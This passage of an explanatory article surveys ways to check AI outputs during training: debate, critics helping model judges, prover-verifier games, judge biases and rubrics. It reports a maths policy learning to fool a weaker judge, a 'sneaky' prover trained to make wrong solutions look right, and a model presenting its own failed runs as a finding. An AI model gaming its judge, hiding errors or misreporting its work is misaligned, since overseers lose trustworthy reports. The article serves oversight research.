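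Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because it makes the expert defend a wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) instead studies open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it has chosen. This is closer to how people use chatbots, although the model can still choose a wrong answer and argue for it persuasively.

Later experiments with people have mostly favoured debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by about seven percentage points, to 70%, while consultancy lowered it by about one point. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, and that consultancy made no significant difference. Accuracy also rose on related subtopics, from 51% to 58%, but that increase could easily be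 due to chance.

### When a critic helps a model judge

A developer who wants thousands of verdicts will probably use a model as the judge, and the results with model judges are less consistent. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a problem and defended its solution. In the debates, another copy of the strong model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. No model had to defend an answer it considered wrong, and the judge could see the whole problem.

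The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score compared with open consultancy. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and wrong solutions.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
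| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

For the three pairs with large gains, the critic lowered the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge did not reject noticeably more correct solutions. The small changes in the other two pairs could both be due to chance. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solution less often with a critic, and treated the criticism as an opinion to summarise instead of a claim to test.

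A developer can measure both before training starts, and may not need a full debate, because a single critique gave most of the benefit and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues could not separate these explanations from differences in general ability. They also didn't train a policy on the verdicts. The Google DeepMind researchers whose maths policy learned to fool a weaker judge did train with debate, and they report that it reduced this kind of reward hacking.

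Debate could still fail if a false argument is so complicated that an opponent who knows the conclusion is wrong can't find the faulty step. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong and nobody knows which, a judge who inspects ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Theorists have designed forms of debate to reduce this risk, but these experiments used simpler ones. Elasky and colleagues also cite a comparison of four oversight methods in which debate did best, but all four became less reliable as the supervised model grew stronger.

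### Training a model to be easy to check

A correct answer is of limited use to people who can't tell that it is correct, and training on correctness alone can make answers harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained an OpenAI model on school maths problems with a reward only for the right answer. The model got much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

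The researchers therefore trained the model, which they call the prover, together with a much smaller model called the verifier. Training repeats these steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. When it is helpful, it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. When it is sneaky, it earns the most for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
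3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

If the sneaky prover finds a way to make wrong solutions look right, the verifier learns not to treat it as evidence of correctness. The helpful prover then has to write in a way that wrong solutions can't easily copy. Ideally, the verifier accepts every solution from the helpful prover, all of which are correct, and rejects every wrong solution, even one written to deceive it by a model of the same kind. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has a stable solution exactly when this ideal is possible, though the proof makes assumptions that real language models don't meet.

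The helpful prover became more accurate over successive rounds, and contractors became faster and more accurate at checking its work. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the starting model's and were correct much more often. But it was less accurate than the model trained only on correctness, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The contractors also became worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. So training that makes a model easier to check may also teach it to hide its mistakes better. In this experiment, the helpful and sneaky provers were the same model under different instructions, so a developer could not release one without the other.

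A version of the reward that put correctness ahead of convincing the verifier worked worse. The researchers suspect that the two roles developed distinct styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning much about correctness. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but it became unstable at a ten-thousandth and did not make the verifier more robust when the two were equal. It is hard to say where a person with 45 seconds would fall on this scale.

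Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating solving from explaining, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) does this. One model learns to find correct solutions, and a second translates them into a form that a weaker verifier can check. Training was stable and had no legibility tax, the main drawback of the original method, but the new method still depends on known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained on many checkable subjects would also be easier to check in other subjects, but they used only school maths and did not test this.

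### Model judges and rubrics

Developers increasingly use language models to judge essays, designs and research plans. These judges are cheap and can read long documents, but surface features also sway them. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges strongly favoured longer arguments and were strongly biased by the order of the debaters in the transcript, so they limited the number of words and had the judge read every debate twice, with the order reversed the second time.

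More recent evidence points to biases that are harder to remove. Palta and colleagues tested one-sided arguments, which swayed models more than people. Gandhi and colleagues used a judge that overrated long, over-accommodating replies. Elasky and colleagues found that hearing only the proposer's defence made judges more likely to agree, whether or not the solution was correct.

Model judges may also favour text written by models. Cognitive Bleed's *AI Research Briefs* summarises a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues, in which GPT-4 preferred model-written text to human-written text 87 to 88% of the time for product descriptions and 77% of the time for scientific abstracts. Some of the model-written texts may have been better, so these figures don't measure bias alone.

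Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier research that identifies systematic faults in model judges, including a preference for their own output. Some forms of adversarial imitation compare a policy's answers with an expert's, and a judge with this bias would be a poor choice for that comparison.

The bias may matter less when a judge compares only the policy's own answers, as in much reinforcement learning, because an equal bonus for all of them doesn't change their ranking. But a model may favor its own work because it scores a certain style highly or misses the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Training would then reinforce that style and those mistakes. This is a reason to be cautious about using the policy as its own judge, as DeepSeek does for tasks that are hard to verify.

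A rubric can make a judge's task more definite by replacing one overall impression with separate criteria. "Gives the maximum daily dose for a child" is easier to check than "gives good medical advice". But adding up the criteria can hide a serious failure. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own everyday tasks, using the criteria it applies to employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues still counted this as failure, because they would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it, and because the models may have earned most of their points on the easier criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, met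 the standard for employees either.

In one task from the October report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and only one covers whether the experiment measured what it was meant to, a clear, well-organised report that makes this mistake could score 90%. The developer could instead make that criterion compulsory, so that any report that fails it scores zero. But the judge would still have to notice the mistake, and a model that had made the same mistake might miss it.

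### Which signal suits which question

The best signal depends mainly on what a checker can establish without relying on the policy's word.

| Kind of question | Most suitable signal | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with an agreed formal statement | Proof checker | The statement may not say what people meant |
| A program or calculation | Hidden, varied tests or a known answer | Untested cases and lucky guesses |
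| A question about a document or data | Debate or a critique, with verified quotations | Missed evidence, or a judge who doesn't check |
| A solution that people need to follow | Prover-verifier training | It needs known answers, and has hardly been tried beyond school maths |
| Writing, design or planning | Specific rubrics, with regular human checks | Bias towards style, and flaws that no criterion covers |
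| A forecast | A reward after the outcome | Long delays, and luck in single cases |

Some questions don't fit any row, such as why an empire fell or whether a new line of research is worth ten years of work. People can often check parts of an answer even if they can't check the whole. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses this kind of checking by a person working with a single model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim gets past one check at most 30% of the time, and past three independent checks less than 3% of the time. But checks that miss the same errors aren't independent, and an answer can draw a false conclusion from true parts.

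A developer can also train on questions with known answers and hope that the resulting habits carry over to questions without them. To test this, the developer can withhold the answers to some questions that experts have settled, train as if nobody knew them, and then measure accuracy. A good result would still leave some doubt, because questions that experts can settle may differ from those they can't. Correcting judges after the fact made people warier of a misleading advisor, but both this method and penalising agreement with false beliefs require someone to know the truth eventually. If nobody ever will, the developer can leave such questions out of reinforcement learning, or reward answers for stating what evidence would change the conclusion, since a judge can at least check whether an answer does this.
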